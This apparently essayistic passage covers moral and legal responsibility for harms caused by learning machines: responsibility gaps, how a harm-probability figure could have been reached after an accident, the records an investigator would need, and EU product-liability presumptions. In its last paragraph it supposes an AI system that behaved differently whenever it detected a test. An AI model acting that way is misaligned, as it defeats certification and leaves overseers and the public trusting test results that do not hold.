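In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. But a machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do things that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

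One reply is that people can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. If someone releases a machine knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable, others can judge that choice. Developers who calculate a probability of harm would find it especially hard to claim surprise, since they have put in writing that the system might cause serious harm. This reply works well when the risk was unreasonable. If the risk was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody does when a patient dies from a rare side effect of a good medicine.

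Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. The AI Act's declaration is a much more limited version of this. Accepting responsibility gives victims someone to hold to account, but it is doubtful whether a volunteer who did nothing wrong can deserve blame just by agreeing to take it.

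Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which concern blame, moral explanation, public accountability and people's sense of their own duties. Closing one needn't close the others. Under strict liability, for example, an injured person can receive compensation even if no one can explain why the system was allowed to run.

The main problem with a probability of harm that nobody believes is that no one may be able to explain it. If the 1 percent prior for the high theory came from a language model's draft and nobody checked it, no one can give the injured people a reason for it. The remedy is to have someone who can defend the number, like the team that owns an earthquake study, even if it isn't their own degree of belief.

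### After the accident

The figure of 3.0 in a million could have come about in several ways:

- The developers gave the high theory 1 percent after studying comparable systems, and nobody knew of a near miss.
- An engineer knew about the near miss and left it out of the records.
- The developers first gave the high theory 5 percent, got a harm probability of 11.4 in a million, and lowered the prior until the system passed.
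- They meant to enter 5 percent and typed 1 by mistake.

In the first case, the figure helps clear the developers of fraud and negligence, though they may still have to pay under strict liability. In the second, the engineer may be at fault, and so may managers who had no procedure for reporting near misses. The third looks like deception if the developers presented the prior as their honest judgement. The fourth is a plain mistake, and sincerely believing the result doesn't excuse failing to check it.

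The certifier can use the probability as an excuse only if it did the checks its role required. A hospital that bought the system and used it only for what the model covered has a stronger excuse, because it had little reason to doubt a certified product. An excuse is irrelevant for the machine, which can't be sued and has no money to pay damages.

An investigator can't tell these cases apart from the number alone. Records of the choices behind it would help:

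| Record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Dated versions of the prior, with the reasons and the name of whoever approved each | Whether anyone could defend the 1 percent, and whether they chose it before seeing the result |
| Every run of the model, including those nobody reported | Whether the developers tried several priors and kept a convenient one |
| Original test logs and reports of near misses | What evidence was missing, and who knew about it |
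| Theories that the team considered and rejected | Whether it overlooked a danger or dismissed it, and why |
| The exact software, settings and trained model | Whether a bug or an approximation error changed the figure |
| The certifier's questions, members' estimates and objections | What the certifier checked, and what it had reason to doubt |
| Decisions on the limit and the definition of harm | Whether someone knowingly accepted this risk on the public's behalf |

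Missing records can count against a manufacturer. Under the product liability directive, someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The same presumption applies if a product lacks logging that the law requires. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as an example of such complexity.

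The investigator has to rely on records because a single accident barely tests the computed probability. The accident is strong evidence about the system, though. Updating the developers' posterior on it raises the probability of the high theory from 0.2 percent to about 67 percent, and next year's probability of harm from 3.0 to about 670 in a million, so nobody should leave the system running. But the accident doesn't show that 3.0 in a million was wrong beforehand, because the developers' calculation already included a small chance that the high theory was true.

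The permit depended on whether the probability of harm was closer to 3.0 or to 12.1 in a million. The second figure is only about four times the first, and the accident is extremely unlikely on either.

Investigators also look at systems because something went wrong with them. Suppose a certifier approves 10,000 systems, whose failures are independent, and each runs for ten years. If 3.0 in a million a year is right for all of them, there is still a 26 percent chance that at least one will cause serious harm. If 12.1 is right, the chance is 70 percent. Learning that at least one has caused serious harm therefore favours the higher figure by less than three to one.

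The investigator may learn more from how the accident happened than from the fact that it happened. If the logs show that the system behaved differently whenever it detected a test, the developers' model was wrong in a way that no choice among its three priors could have fixed. The investigator would then want to know whether anyone had raised that possibility before the release and, if so, what the developers did about it.
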